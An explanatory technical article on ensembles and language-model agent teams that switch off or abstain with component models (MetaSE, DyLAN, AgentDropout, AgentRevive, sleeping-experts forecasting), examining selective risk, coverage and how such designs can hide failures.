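# AI systems that switch off their own component models, and how to judge their reliability

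## How a system of several models switches parts off

An ensemble is an AI system that combines the outputs of several models into one answer by voting or averaging. Its component models all do the same job, such as sorting photographs or forecasting hospital admissions. Some ensembles also contain a selector, which estimates how useful each component model is and chooses which models to run or which outputs to count. Deactivation means switching off a component model because the selector rates it poorly. A system can also abstain, which means giving no answer on a case.

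People build such systems because a model that works well in one setting often works badly in another. CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, lists several ways to combine the outputs: take the majority answer, accept an answer only when the models agree, or let a person review all the outputs and decide. Running every model all the time is expensive, though, and adding models does not always help. *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) reports that teams of language models did best on three standard tests only within a narrow range of team sizes, and that adding members seemingly irrelevant to the task lowered accuracy.

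### Ten models, three of them running

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems*, describe a system small enough to follow in full. MetaSE reads motion sensors of the kind found in phones and names what the wearer is doing, such as walking or sitting. It has a pool of ten models, but only three are active at a time, to save battery and computing time. The sensor data arrive in short windows, and in each window the system goes through four steps:

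1. The three active models each name an activity.
2. A tiny classifier attached to each model, its rejecter, accepts or rejects that model's answer.
3. The accepted models vote, and clear-cut answers weigh more.
4. A lookup table picks a substitute for each rejected model. The substitute starts work in the next window.

The rejecter's inputs include the gap between the model's top two probabilities, the agreement of the other two active models, and the number of times the model's answer has changed over its last five windows. Another input measures whether the model's internal representation of the data resembles the ones it normally forms for that activity. Lee and colleagues trained each rejecter on labelled examples to tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones. The lookup table also comes from the training data. If the rejecter rejects model 4's answer "sitting", for example,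 the table shows how often each idle model was right on the training examples that model 4 wrongly labelled as sitting.

The design relies on errors that persist. In the data that Lee and colleagues examined, a model that was wrong in one window was much more likely than usual to be wrong in the next, as long as the person kept doing the same thing. Averaging their results over sixteen combinations of dataset and model type gives an accuracy of 87.8% for a fixed trio of models, 89.4% for MetaSE, which started with the same trio and switched models in and out, and 88.9% for all ten models voting together. On a small Raspberry Pi computer, MetaSE took 25.5 milliseconds per window, compared with 68.5 for all ten models.

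The system could have been more accurate. In about 94.6% of windows, at least one of the ten models had the right answer. Some of those right answers must be luck, since ten models were choosing among only six activities. Still, in roughly one window in twenty, the system gave a wrong answer when at least one model had the right one.

### How long a model stays off, and on what evidence

A system can switch a model off for a single case or for a longer period. Softmax Response, a simpler method that Lee and colleagues ran for comparison, drops any model whose top probability falls below a threshold, then considers every model again on the next case. In MetaSE, a rejected model loses its vote immediately and stays off until the lookup table selects it again. On one dataset, the three active models stayed the same for a median of three windows between replacements, and a mean of 9.2.

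A system can also remove models permanently, as does the algorithm Kolter and Maloof (2007) describe in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*. It is designed for data whose right answers change over time, such as which e-mails a professor counts as important from one semester to the next. Each model starts with a weight of 1, and each mistake multiplies its weight by a factor β, typically 0.5. The algorithm rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then deletes any model below a threshold θ, which Kolter and Maloof set at 0.01 in their most extensive experiment. With β at 0.5 and θ at 0.01, if two models start together and one makes seven more mistakes than the other, its weight is at most 1/128 of the largest, about 0.008, and the algorithm deletes it. The algorithm never deletes the last remaining model, and it adds a new one whenever the ensemble as a whole makes a mistake.

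That method is old but still used for comparison. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) includes a milder version, in which a mistake multiplies a model's weight by about 0.9 and a correct answer multiplies it by 1.1. Systems with the same name can therefore differ considerably in how quickly they stop using a model.

The permanent choice of models often comes before the system handles its first real case. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) ranks candidate models for reading cervical cell images, compares ensembles of the best two, three and four, and prefers the smallest that keeps most of the benefit. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest to detect harmful German posts, chooses its language models by their scores on held-back parts of the training data. It also discards any candidate that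 puts far fewer test posts in the majority class than the training data would suggest. This check can be run without knowing the right answers, but if the test posts really did differ from the training posts, it could discard a candidate that classified them correctly.

These systems draw on four sources for their estimates:

- A model's own confidence costs nothing extra once the model has run. It can stay high on wrong answers, especially when conditions differ from those in training.
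- The ratings of its peers, usually just agreement with the other models, also come free. They count against a model that is right on its own.
- A separate selector, like MetaSE's rejecters, can learn the failure patterns of a particular model. Routers, which send each question to a chosen model, often have to decide before that model has produced anything.
- Past results are the most direct evidence of skill, and they go stale when the task changes.

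MetaSE decides which component models to switch off using rejecters and a lookup table of past results. The rejecters are separate selectors whose inputs include confidence and peer agreement.

Individual accuracy is not enough to decide which models to combine, and trying to correct for this can make the results worse. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports error rates for two-model ensembles in one comparison on medical exam questions. Under a plain majority vote, choosing the two individually strongest models gave an error rate of 0.181, while a rule that also tried to avoid redundant models gave 0.264. The paper's own selection method reached 0.171, but it also combined the answers differently, so selection alone may not explain the improvement.

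The longer a model stays off, the harder it is to check whether switching it off was the right decision. A model that is excluded from the vote on one case has often already run, so its answer can be compared with the correct one. An idle model produces no answer, so to find out whether it would have done better, someone has to do a shadow run, which means running the model and recording its output without using it. After a permanent deletion, a shadow run is possible only if someone kept a copy of the model.

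### Coverage, selective risk and the cases left out

Sometimes all three of MetaSE's rejecters reject their models in the same window. The system then ignores the rejections and lets all three models vote, so it answers every window and its accuracy is measured over all of them. A designer could instead have made the system abstain in these cases. With the same models and rejecters, the published accuracy would probably be higher, but some windows would have no answer.

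The theory of abstention goes back to Chow's work of 1957 and his paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a skipped case a penalty of c. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example c = 0.2. The system then answers only when p is above 0.8, so a true probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. Other versions set no penalty for skipping. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes one that answers as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate in each class under a limit.

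El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, supplied the definitions that most later work uses. They split the system into a predictor f, which produces an answer, and a selection function g, which is 1 when the system gives that answer and 0 when it abstains. (They also allow values in between, for systems that abstain at random.) With ℓ for the loss on a case, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise:

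- coverage = E[g(X)], the share of cases that the system attempts;
- selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / coverage, the error rate on the attempted cases.

Selective accuracy is 1 minus selective risk. Moving the threshold changes both coverage and risk, and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

If a system receives 1,000 cases, attempts 700 and gets 665 right, its selective accuracy is 95%, its coverage is 70%, and it has answered 66.5% of all cases correctly. With a higher threshold, it might attempt 500 and get 490 right.

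| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases attempted | 700 | 500 |
| Right answers | 665 | 490 |
| Wrong answers | 35 | 10 |
| Coverage | 70% | 50% |
| Selective accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Selective risk | 5% | 2% |
| Share of all cases answered correctly | 66.5% | 49% |

Selective accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, but 175 fewer people get a right answer. The change removes 25 wrong answers and adds 200 skipped cases, so by Chow's reasoning it is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than eight times as bad as no answer. The two accuracy figures alone are not enough to judge this.

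If the system also had to answer the 300 cases it skips at the lower threshold, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5%, if all those answers were wrong, to 96.5%, if all were right.

In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) tested a deliberately small language model on a standard reading test. Raising its confidence threshold from 0.20 to 0.68 reduced selective risk, the error rate on the questions it answered, from 32.45% to 15.43%. It also reduced coverage, the share of questions it answered, from 96.65% to 47.92%. As a result, the share of all questions answered correctly (coverage multiplied by selective accuracy) fell from 65.3% to 40.5%.

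*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports that a DeepMind language model's error rate on school mathematics fell from 12.7% to 2.7% when it could skip 30% of the questions. The lower rate covers only the questions it answered, so it can make the model look much better than it is. If its answers were otherwise the same, it would have got about 19 of every 30 skipped questions right.

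Two systems can therefore be compared only at the same coverage or along their whole curves. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) similarly divides the field's measures into those that fix the share of rejected cases and those that track performance across a range of settings.

A system that rejects every case makes no errors, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out, and sometimes this is the only way to guarantee zero risk. They studied a strategy that answers only when all the rules consistent with the training data agree. If one of the candidate rules is perfect, the strategy never errs. With finitely many candidates, it also rejects fewer cases as the training data grow, but this isn't guaranteed with infinitely many. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution of cases on which any system that guarantees zero risk must reject everything.

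The selective risk of a system that attempts nothing is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention of setting it to 0. This does no harm in the paper's main comparisons, which set each threshold to reach a target coverage of 80% or 90% and report that target beside the risk. In a ranking by selective risk alone, however, a system that never answers would tie with a perfect one.

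### Where a failure can disappear

Switching can hide a failure when the selector misjudges a component model. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule, which is optimal when the probabilities are right, stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on accuracy in MetaSE by replaying the sensor data and using the true labels to correct one kind of mistake at a time. Keeping every model that a rejecter had wrongly turned down changed accuracy by 0.10 points on average. Removing every wrong model that a rejecter had let through raised it by 2.84 points.

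Wrongly switching off a model therefore does little harm in this system. That seems unsurprising, since the ten models share the same design and two others still vote, and it may not hold for a system in which one model has information the others lack. Even MetaSE did worse than the fixed trio on one dataset in the windows where at most two of the ten models were right. Because the system answers every window, its accuracy figure includes these losses, but it does not show that deactivation caused them.

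When a system abstains on a case it would have got wrong, that failure doesn't appear in its error rate. Jhawar and colleagues built a system that judges from two-dimensional video whether two tiny fluid-filled sacs are still joined by a thin neck. They tested it on eleven real pairs whose true state they knew from three-dimensional images. It judged eight correctly and abstained on the other three, for a selective risk (the error rate on attempted cases) of 0 at a coverage (the share of cases attempted) of 72.7%. The three it skipped included the only pair that had actually separated. When forced to answer, the system wrongly classified that pair as connected.

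The system was right to skip that case, and Jhawar and colleagues report the answer it gave when forced. But all eight pairs behind the perfect score were connected, so a program that always output "connected" would have scored just as well. The only evidence on whether the system can recognise a separated pair comes from the skipped case, and it is available because the researchers knew the true answer and recorded the forced one. When researchers have true answers for only a sample of the skipped cases, they can still estimate the system's accuracy on the rest by auditing that sample.

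## Language-model teams that drop their weakest members

MetaSE's rejecters learned from labelled examples which answers to turn down. Some teams of language models drop members without labelled examples, by having the models rate each other's answers. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; revised 2024) describes an early system of this kind, DyLAN.

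Papers on such teams call the component models agents. In DyLAN, nearly all the agents run on the same model, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and differ only in their opening instructions. One agent's instructions describe it as a lawyer who is good at law, politics and history, while others describe a doctor, a programmer or an economist. These agents therefore have the same underlying knowledge and probably make many of the same errors.

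### How a discussion runs

On a multiple-choice question, DyLAN works like this:

1. Every agent answers the question.
2. If more than two thirds of the agents give the same answer, the system stops and outputs it.
3. Otherwise, each agent receives the previous round's answers, in shuffled order, and answers again.
4. Partway through, on average in the third round, another copy of the language model acts as a ranker. It reads the current answers and picks the best two. The agents that wrote them carry on, and the system deactivates the rest for that question.
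5. After four rounds at most, the system outputs the most common answer.

Liu and colleagues took the two-thirds rule from work on computer networks with faulty machines, where a group needs at least 3p + 1 members to tolerate p faulty ones. So they use teams of four, which can tolerate one agent that disagrees. But the theory only works if no more than p members are faulty, and four copies of one model can easily make the same mistake. If three of them do and the fourth is right, the discussion ends at once with the wrong answer.

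In a team of four, the ranker runs only when no three agents agree. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the four-agent team made 4.39 calls to the model per question, barely more than one per agent, so it must have answered most questions without running the ranker or deactivating any agent.

### The Agent Importance Score

The ranker switches agents off for a single question. DyLAN can also choose a team for a whole subject or task by putting a larger pool of candidates through a trial. During the trial, each agent rates every answer it receives from the previous round from 1 to 5, and the system rescales each agent's ratings to add up to 1. The Agent Importance Score combines these ratings, giving more weight to those from important agents.

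The calculation starts from the last round and works backwards. In the last round, the system splits a total weight of 1 equally among the agents whose answers agree. (In programming tasks, it splits the weight among the agents whose code has no syntax errors.) For each earlier round:

I(t−1, i) = Σⱼ I(t, j) × w(t−1, i, j)

Here I(t, j) is the importance of agent j in round t, and w(t−1, i, j) is agent j's rating of the answer that agent i gave in round t−1. An agent's score on a question is the sum of its importance over all rounds. DyLAN averages each agent's scores over the trial questions and keeps the agents with the highest averages.

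Suppose that A, B and C discuss a question for two rounds and finish with equal weights of 1/3. In the second round, they rate the first-round answers as follows:

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From agent A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| From agent B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| From agent C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Importance in the first round | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The last round adds the same 1/3 to every agent's score, so the ranking stays the same. If the team has only two places, C is dropped. No step in the calculation uses the correct answer, so C is dropped even if its first-round answer was the only right one.

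An agent that sticks to a different answer does even worse. Suppose A and B finish in agreement and C does not. A and B start with a weight of 1/2 each and C with 0, so C's ratings, the only ones that favoured C, have no effect. The first-round figures become 0.45 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.20 for C. Adding the last round brings A to 0.95 and B to 0.85, while C stays at 0.20.

DyLAN usually won't drop an agent over a single question like this, because it averages over many questions. The agent most at risk is one that is regularly right when the others are wrong, and removing that agent would harm the team most. However, a model may recognise a good argument that it failed to produce itself. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the mathematician agent gave the correct answer and the others then adopted it.

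Liu and colleagues tested whether the ratings track real contributions by measuring how far the ratings diverged from Shapley values in teams of three. An agent's Shapley value here is the average change in accuracy when the agent joins a team, taken over different possible teams, so computing it requires the correct answers. When at least one agent's role matched the subject, the ratings diverged by 0.229 thousandths, compared with 0.359 thousandths for the assumption that all agents contribute equally. When no role matched, the ratings did slightly worse than that assumption, at 0.347 thousandths compared with 0.327 thousandths.

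The ratings seem least useful when none of the agents has a relevant role. They also produced some odd matches between roles and subjects. High school computer science was among the doctor's best subjects, and medical genetics was among the lawyer's.

### What DyLAN gained with GPT-3.5

The largest gain from choosing one team for a whole benchmark came on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Liu and colleagues started with six agents that write code and six that review it, and used the importance scores to keep four of each. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.9%, which is 11 more problems solved, and calls per problem fell from 23.04 to 16.85.

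Team size alone doesn't explain this. Eight agents picked at random solved 75.6%, and eight picked by GPT-4 from descriptions of their roles solved 78.0%. GPT-4 left out the unit tester and the syntax checker, which run or check the code, whereas selection by importance score always kept the agents with such tools. Peer ratings may work better here because some agents bring in outside evidence.

On MMLU, cutting the team from seven agents to four raised accuracy from 69.5% to 70.5%. A single GPT-3.5 agent scored 66.4%.

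Liu and colleagues also tested the ranker's effect by running DyLAN without deactivating any agents during the discussion. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.9% on MMLU and from 35.7% to 33.8% on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. In the MATH test all four agents had identical instructions, so the ranker was choosing between different attempts by one model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the ranker filters out temporary mistakes such as hallucinations, which fits this result better than the idea that it removes unsuitable specialists.

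These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, DyLAN's advantage over a single agent on HumanEval shrank from 9.7 points with GPT-3.5 to 3.7 points with GPT-4, the better model.

### Twenty questions in college mathematics

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 25 points on individual MMLU subjects. The 25-point gain was in college mathematics, where accuracy rose from 40% to 65% when DyLAN kept the economist, lawyer, programmer and mathematician.

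Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the MMLU test set. The full set has 100 college mathematics questions, so this result should rest on about 20. The published percentages are consistent with this, since a plausible number of questions reproduces the scores for each of the five subjects that the paper reports separately, and the resulting totals reproduce its combined accuracies of 63.5% and 73.6%.

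| Subject | Questions | Right with seven agents | Right with the chosen four |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Management | 21 | 16 | 19 |
| High school statistics | 43 | 28 | 32 |
| Clinical knowledge | 53 | 37 | 40 |
| Public relations | 22 | 12 | 13 |
| All five | 159 | 101 | 117 |

The 25-point gain therefore amounts to five questions. Even if five answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in sixteen. This was also the largest gain among 57 subjects, so luck probably explains part of it. The team that GPT-4 picked from the role descriptions scored 60%, one question fewer.

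The selection trial also used the test questions. Liu and colleagues report results for trials covering 1%, 10% and 100% of the dataset, and the headline figures for HumanEval and the five MMLU subjects come from the 100% trials. This is much less serious than training on the test set, because the trial doesn't use the answers, but it still selects the team whose members rated each other well on those exact questions.

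The overlap probably made little difference. When the trial used 10% of the questions, leaving 90% of the test new, the chosen teams scored 72.2% on the five subjects and 82.3% on HumanEval. The small number of questions is the bigger reason to distrust the 25-point figure.

### Learning from scored questions whom to remove

*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses correct answers to choose which agents to drop, but only for 40 training questions per benchmark. This is closer to selecting models by their past scores, as in epidemic forecasting, than to having agents rate each other.

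The system treats the team as a network in which each possible message between two agents has a weight, initially 0.5, that sets the probability that the message gets through. It samples 10 or 20 versions of the network, runs them on training questions, and raises the weights of messages that appear in the more accurate versions. It then removes from each round the agents whose messages have the lowest total weight, usually 10% or 20% of them. Finally, it trains the remaining network again and removes the messages with the lowest weights.

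An agent can be dropped from one round and still take part in the next. Once training ends, though, the same choice applies to the whole test, so a dropped agent cannot contribute in that round even on a question where it is needed. Training uses the correct answers, so if an agent disagrees with the others and its message leads the team to the right answer, the weight of that message tends to rise.

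Wang and colleagues compared AgentDropout with the same team left intact, averaging accuracy over six tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, average accuracy rose from 65.72% to 68.70%, while the agents' input fell from about 4.7 million tokens (pieces of text) to about 3.3 million. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3, average accuracy rose from 92.69% to 93.72%.

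Learning which agents to remove improves the result, but some of the benefit comes from having fewer agents or messages, whichever they are. When Wang and colleagues removed agents at random but still learned which connections to cut, the Llama team averaged 66.69%, about a point better than the intact team and two points worse than the full method. Removing 80% of agents and connections still gave 66.01%, slightly more than the intact team.

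### Correcting an output before rejecting it

*AgentDropoutV2* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) checks each output separately and gives the agent a chance to fix it, because a wrong answer may need only a small correction. The system runs on AutoGen, a common framework for agent teams, in a setting where every agent sees every message.

Before an agent's message goes out, a language model called the rectifier checks it against five descriptions of known errors. The system picks the five that best fit the question from a pool. GPT-4o compiled this pool from failed runs on training questions, with access to the correct answers. If the rectifier finds any of the five errors, it sends the agent feedback and the agent tries again. The system discards a message that still fails after three correction attempts. If no messages remain, it restarts the discussion.

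Here the system switches off a message, and the agent that wrote it can still speak later. The rectifier is also instructed to presume that the agent is right unless it finds a fatal error whose correction would change the final answer. An agent that correctly disagrees with the others has a better chance of being heard under these rules than under peer rating, because disagreement alone is not a reason to reject it. But that chance depends on the rectifier, which in the main test was the same small model as the agents, Qwen3-8B.

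AutoGen's average accuracy over nine mathematics tests was 48.95% without checks and 55.25% with them. Rejecting flagged messages without trying to correct them gave 50.61%, so most of the improvement came from correction. The check also has to be relevant, because accuracy was 50.21% with five error descriptions drawn at random from the pool.

However, the average gives every test equal weight, and some have very few questions. The steps in the scores imply 30 questions in each of two AIME contests (hard American school competitions) and 40 in another contest, AMC23. The 14 additional correct answers on these three tests account for about three quarters of the 6.3-point gain. When the agents used the smaller Qwen3-4B with the same error pool, the gain was only 1.2 points.

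Wang and colleagues also report how often messages passed, though these rates don't separate correct messages from incorrect ones. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 60.1% of messages passed the first check, and the rectifier flagged the rest. AutoGen without any checks got 91.36% of the final answers right, so the rectifier probably flagged many sound messages, although some may have contained real errors that the team later corrected. On the AIME questions, the system eventually rejected more than 60% of messages.

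### Letting an agent come back

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taming "Zombie" Agents*, object to permanent removal, which they call hard pruning. They argue that an agent may hallucinate in one round or lack some information, then recover after reading the other agents' messages. If the system has already removed that agent, it loses the agent's later contributions. Zhang and colleagues presented their alternative, AgentRevive, at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026.

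AgentRevive puts each agent in one of three states. An active agent writes a new answer each round. An agent on standby writes nothing new, but the system passes on a summary of its previous answer, and the agent can become active again. A terminated agent is removed permanently. A small neural network chooses the state from the agent's previous state, its own responses and the messages it has received. To reduce the effect of chance on these decisions, the system makes several passes over a question and keeps only the agents that avoid termination in at least 60% of them.

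Standby is a sensible answer to temporary mistakes, but AgentRevive has much the same difficulty as DyLAN in telling a mistake from a correct answer that only one agent gives. Zhang and colleagues train the network with a reward that combines the team's score on the task with a penalty for what they call hallucination risk. The penalty is based on the distance between each active agent's message and the average message of all the active agents. An agent that alone has the right answer is far from that average, just like one that has made something up.

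The paper's own analysis of the trained network fits this concern. It used a statistical model to predict changes of state from an agent's risk score, the consistency of the messages it received, and the round. A high risk score was by far the strongest predictor of a move from active to standby (coefficient 0.82). Consistency among the neighbours' messages was the best predictor of a return to active (0.69), while the agent's own risk score hardly mattered (−0.09). So the system tends to suspend an agent when it differs from the others and to bring it back when the others agree among themselves. If they agree on a wrong answer, a correct agent that was suspended may return too late to help.

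The task score, however, could lead the network to keep dissenters, because the reward would fall if suspending them led to wrong answers in training. Results on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common falsehoods, provide some support for this. Agents could easily agree on a falsehood there, yet AgentRevive scored 65.49% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 63.62% for AgentDropout and 57.59% for a single agent.

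Over six tests with the same model, AgentRevive averaged 66.20% and AgentDropout 63.87%. With DeepSeek-V3, the averages were 90.15% and 88.75%. Five of the tests also appear in the AgentDropout paper, and AgentDropout's scores on them match that paper's to two decimal places. Since these models' answers vary from run to run, Zhang and colleagues probably used the published scores instead of running AgentDropout again. This is common practice, but if so, small differences in set-up could explain part of a gap of one or two points.

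These results also do not fully support the claim about recovery, because the main experiments do not compare the system with a version that lacks only the standby state. Zhang and colleagues tested versions that chose states at random, passed on messages from agents in every state, or kept the connections of terminated agents, and all did worse. But the improvement could still come from a better choice of agents or messages, with the revivals adding little. The experiments also used at most five agents, so they provide little evidence about larger teams.

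### Counting the correct agents that were removed

These four papers measure the whole team's accuracy and the number of calls or tokens it uses. None gives, among its main results, the share of removed agents or messages that were correct. The accuracy gains imply that removal did more good than harm on most of the tests, but each gain is a net figure, the answers removal corrected minus those it spoiled. On MATH, for example, DyLAN's ranker raised accuracy by 1.9 points, or about 95 more correct answers out of 5,000. It could have corrected 95 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 395 and spoiled 300.

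An agent deactivated during a discussion has normally answered at least once, so researchers could easily record how often its last answer was right and how often the team then got the question wrong. An agent that had the right answer in round two might have abandoned it in round three, so for a fuller test, researchers would keep the agent running and see what difference it made.

DyLAN cut three agents from its MMLU team before the discussion started. When a system excludes agents this way, running them on the test questions without counting their answers would show how often one of them was right when the team was wrong.

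## Online forecasters whose member models may sit out

A forecaster usually learns the right answer soon after each forecast, so a system that combines forecasts can keep rating its component models while it runs. An online system does this by adjusting the models' weights after every outcome. Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, worked out how to do this when some models abstain. They call these models specialists, and later papers call them sleeping experts. A model is awake in a round if it gives a forecast and asleep if it doesn't.

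The motivating example is sorting news articles into categories such as politics or sport. A system could have one model per word, roughly 100,000 in all, each active only when its word appears in the article. In this example, a model is inactive because it has nothing to contribute. The theory applies whatever the reason, including when a selector switches models off.

### The weighting rule and its guarantee

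Suppose that N models forecast the probability of rain each day. Each model starts with a weight of 1/N, and every round has three steps:

1. The system averages the probabilities from the awake models, in proportion to their weights. This average is its own forecast.
2. Once the outcome is known, the system multiplies each awake model's weight by the probability that the model gave the outcome, divided by the probability that the average gave it.
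3. The system leaves the weights of the sleeping models alone.

Freund and colleagues score these forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

The rule comes with a guarantee, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let p be the probability that an awake model gave the outcome and q the probability that the system gave it. The update multiplies the model's weight by p/q, so the logarithm of the weight changes by ln p − ln q. That is exactly the system's loss minus the model's loss. Adding up the changes over all the rounds in which the model was awake gives:

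system's total loss − model's total loss = ln(final weight) − ln(starting weight)

The update moves weight between awake models but doesn't change their combined weight, so all N weights still add up to 1 and no single weight can exceed 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most ln 1 − ln(1/N) = ln N.

Over the rounds in which a given model is awake, the system's total loss exceeds that model's by at most ln N, where N is the number of models. This holds for every model at once and for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the system fail. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) extended the result to other ways of scoring forecasts. For squared error on probabilities, the limit is half as large.

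The guarantee is weakest for models that are rarely awake. With ten models, ln N is 2.30, which is negligible when spread over 1,000 rounds. For a model that was awake in only ten rounds, it allows an excess loss of 0.23 per round, so the system could typically give the outcome a probability about a fifth lower than the model did.

### A sleeping model overtakes one that was tested

For example, a system might have three models with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the third sits out and the other two forecast the outcome with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the system's forecast is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4) / 0.75, or about 0.667.

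| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability given to the outcome | 0.8 | 0.4 | asleep |
| Weight multiplied by | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Weight after | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Models 2 and 3 started with equal weights. Model 3 now has the higher weight, although we have learned nothing about it. If all three models are awake in the next round, model 3's forecast will count for more than model 2's.

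Leaving a sleeping model's weight unchanged has the same effect as assuming that the model gave the system's own forecast. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) makes this assumption explicitly and notes that the system therefore doesn't need to compute the sleeping models.

The rule gives model 3 a weight of 0.25 regardless of what it would have forecast, but a shadow run could have changed that weight a lot. If the model would have given the outcome a probability of 0.1, counting that forecast would have cut its weight to about 0.05. If it would have given 0.9, its weight would have risen to about 0.31.

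This is a reasonable default when a model sleeps for reasons unrelated to its skill. It is easier to exploit when a model can choose its rounds, because a model that sleeps whenever it expects to do worse than the average never loses weight for those rounds. (People who score epidemic forecasters have a similar problem with teams that skip weeks.)

### Rounds when every good model is asleep

The guarantee compares the system with a model only in the rounds when that model was awake. If a selector wrongly switches off the best model for a month, the comparison with that model excludes that month, and the system can perform badly throughout it without violating the guarantee.

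In an extreme case, only one model is awake and it gives the outcome a probability of 0.01. The system has to give the same forecast, for a loss of 4.61. Its excess loss over the awake model is zero, so the guarantee holds. The model's weight doesn't change either, because p and q are equal. The same is true of any forecast a model makes alone, however bad, unless it gives the outcome a probability of exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite.

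Freund and colleagues point out that comparing the system with the single best model makes little sense when there may be no model that is awake in every round, so their main theorem compares it with a fixed mixture of models. It follows that if exactly one member of a group of k out of N models is awake in each round, the system's total loss exceeds the group's by at most k ln(N/k). For two models out of ten, that is 3.22 in total over all rounds. The bound is valuable only if such a group exists and predicts well. An earlier result by Avrim Blum, which Freund and colleagues describe, assumed that at least one infallible model was awake in every round.

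Later work uses stricter comparisons. *Ranking regret* compares the system with the best fixed ranking of the models, always using the highest-ranked one that is awake. *Policy regret* compares it with the best rule for choosing a model from each possible set of awake models. *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2015) shows that a limit on policy regret implies one on ranking regret, which implies one on the model-by-model comparison. These measures can detect a system that relies on the wrong awake model, but not a selector that put the right model to sleep, because the comparison can only use models that are awake.

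In *Dying Experts*, Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta (2019) cite evidence that achieving the best possible ranking regret takes an impractical amount of computation when models can sleep and wake in any pattern. They therefore studied an easier case, in which a model that goes to sleep never wakes again, and found efficient algorithms with the best achievable guarantee. Their results don't help anyone decide whether a model should have been removed, because the system in their setting doesn't choose which models disappear.

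*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) assumes that at least one model is awake in every round, and notes that this loses no generality because rounds in which every model sleeps don't count toward regret. That is fine for a theorem about regret, but if a deployed system gives no forecast when all its models are asleep, its regret doesn't show how many cases it skipped.

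If a model has been inactive for a long time, its weights may reflect conditions that no longer hold. *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) refers to a risk of "overfitting" to such models, and compares the system with sequences of models rather than with fixed models.

### Waking biased weather models at the right time

In most of this theory, someone or something outside the system decides which models are active. The system in Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre's *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) has to make that decision itself. It combines eleven temperature forecasts for French weather stations. Four are deliberately biased, taken from the low and high ends of the range produced by an ensemble weather model. For example, the ensemble gives a 10% chance that the temperature will fall below the lowest of these four forecasts.

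These four models are bad on average, so a method that weights models by past results soon gives them almost no weight. But when an unexpected cold spell arrives, their low forecasts may be the only ones that are close. By then their weights are too small to affect the combined forecast, and the cold spell is usually over before the weights recover.

Pfitzner and colleagues let four biased models sleep on ordinary days, which protects those models' weights. The other seven models are always awake. A selector made of decision trees predicts the error the combined forecast would have without the four biased models. If it predicts that this forecast will be at least 0.5°C too warm, it wakes the two models that are biased low. If it predicts that the forecast will be at least 0.5°C too cold, it wakes the two that are biased high. Otherwise all four sleep. If the selector keeps waking a biased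 model at the wrong times, that model's weight falls.

The test covered 33 stations and 18 forecast horizons, from 6 to 84 hours ahead, using data from March 2020 to September 2023. The root-mean-square error fell from 1.24°C to 1.21°C. The system was statistically significantly better for 36.4% of the combinations of station and horizon, and significantly worse for none. The improvement was larger in difficult conditions. For early-winter temperatures within a degree of freezing, when forecasters need to know whether to expect rain or snow, the error fell from 1.45°C to 1.29°C.

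The clearest example comes from the mountain town of Chamonix in December 2021, when every model except the two low ones was far too warm. The ordinary method still mostly followed the model with the best past record. The new system switched on the low models and came closer to the observed temperatures on almost every day. At four stations, however, including Montpellier and Perpignan, switching on the biased models didn't generally reduce the large errors.

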